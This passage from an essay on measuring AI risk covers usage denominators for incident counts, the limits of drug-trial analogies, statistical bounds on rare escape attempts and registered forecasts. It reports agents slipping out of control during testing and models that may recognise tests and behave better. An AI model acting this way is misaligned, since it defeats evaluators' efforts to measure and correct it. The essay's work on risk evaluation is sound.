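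Incident counts also mean little unless readers know how often people use a system. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) identifies the lack of this usage data as a main obstacle. OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That would be about one run in ten if it did 800 test runs, but about one in 100,000 if it did eight million. A useful report would therefore include the number of runs as well as the number of incidents.

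### Dangers without a control group

The comparison with drugs fails for a catastrophe that has never happened. A drug trial has a defined outcome, such as a heart attack, and a control group that shows how often it happens without the drug. No such trial is possible for the risk that advanced AI destroys civilisation, because there is only one civilisation to observe.

Parts of the problem can still be tested in this way. Misuse suits drug-style trials best, because researchers can give some novices an AI system and others only the internet, and compare how well they plan a biological attack. OpenAI published a small trial like this in January 2024, with 100 participants, and found at most a slight advantage for those using GPT-4. Loss of control suits such trials less well. Developers can compare a model with and without a safeguard, but a model, unlike a drug, may recognise the test and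 behave better than it otherwise would. It is hard to imagine a trial that would test whether AI will concentrate power.

Even a perfect test result provides little evidence about rare disasters. If a model makes no attempt to escape in 3,000 realistic runs, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that it would try in fewer than about one run in 1,000. If customers run the model a million times a day, that rate still allows for up to about 1,000 attempts daily.

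Developers could at least register forecasts of events that anyone can check. A company might record a 20 per cent chance that one of its agents will break into another organisation's system within a year. One such forecast proves little, but after 50, outsiders could see whether events the company gave a 20 per cent chance had happened about a fifth of the time. That would give people some reason to trust or distrust its estimates of larger dangers, though skill at predicting break-ins may not carry over to predicting extinction.

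A registered warning has to be worded precisely. Dario Amodei's September 2026 warning about rogue agents applied only if companies did not give more time to safeguards. If nothing has happened a year later, he may have been wrong, or companies may have listened to him. A registered version would have specified beforehand how much extra time for safeguards would count as heeding the warning.
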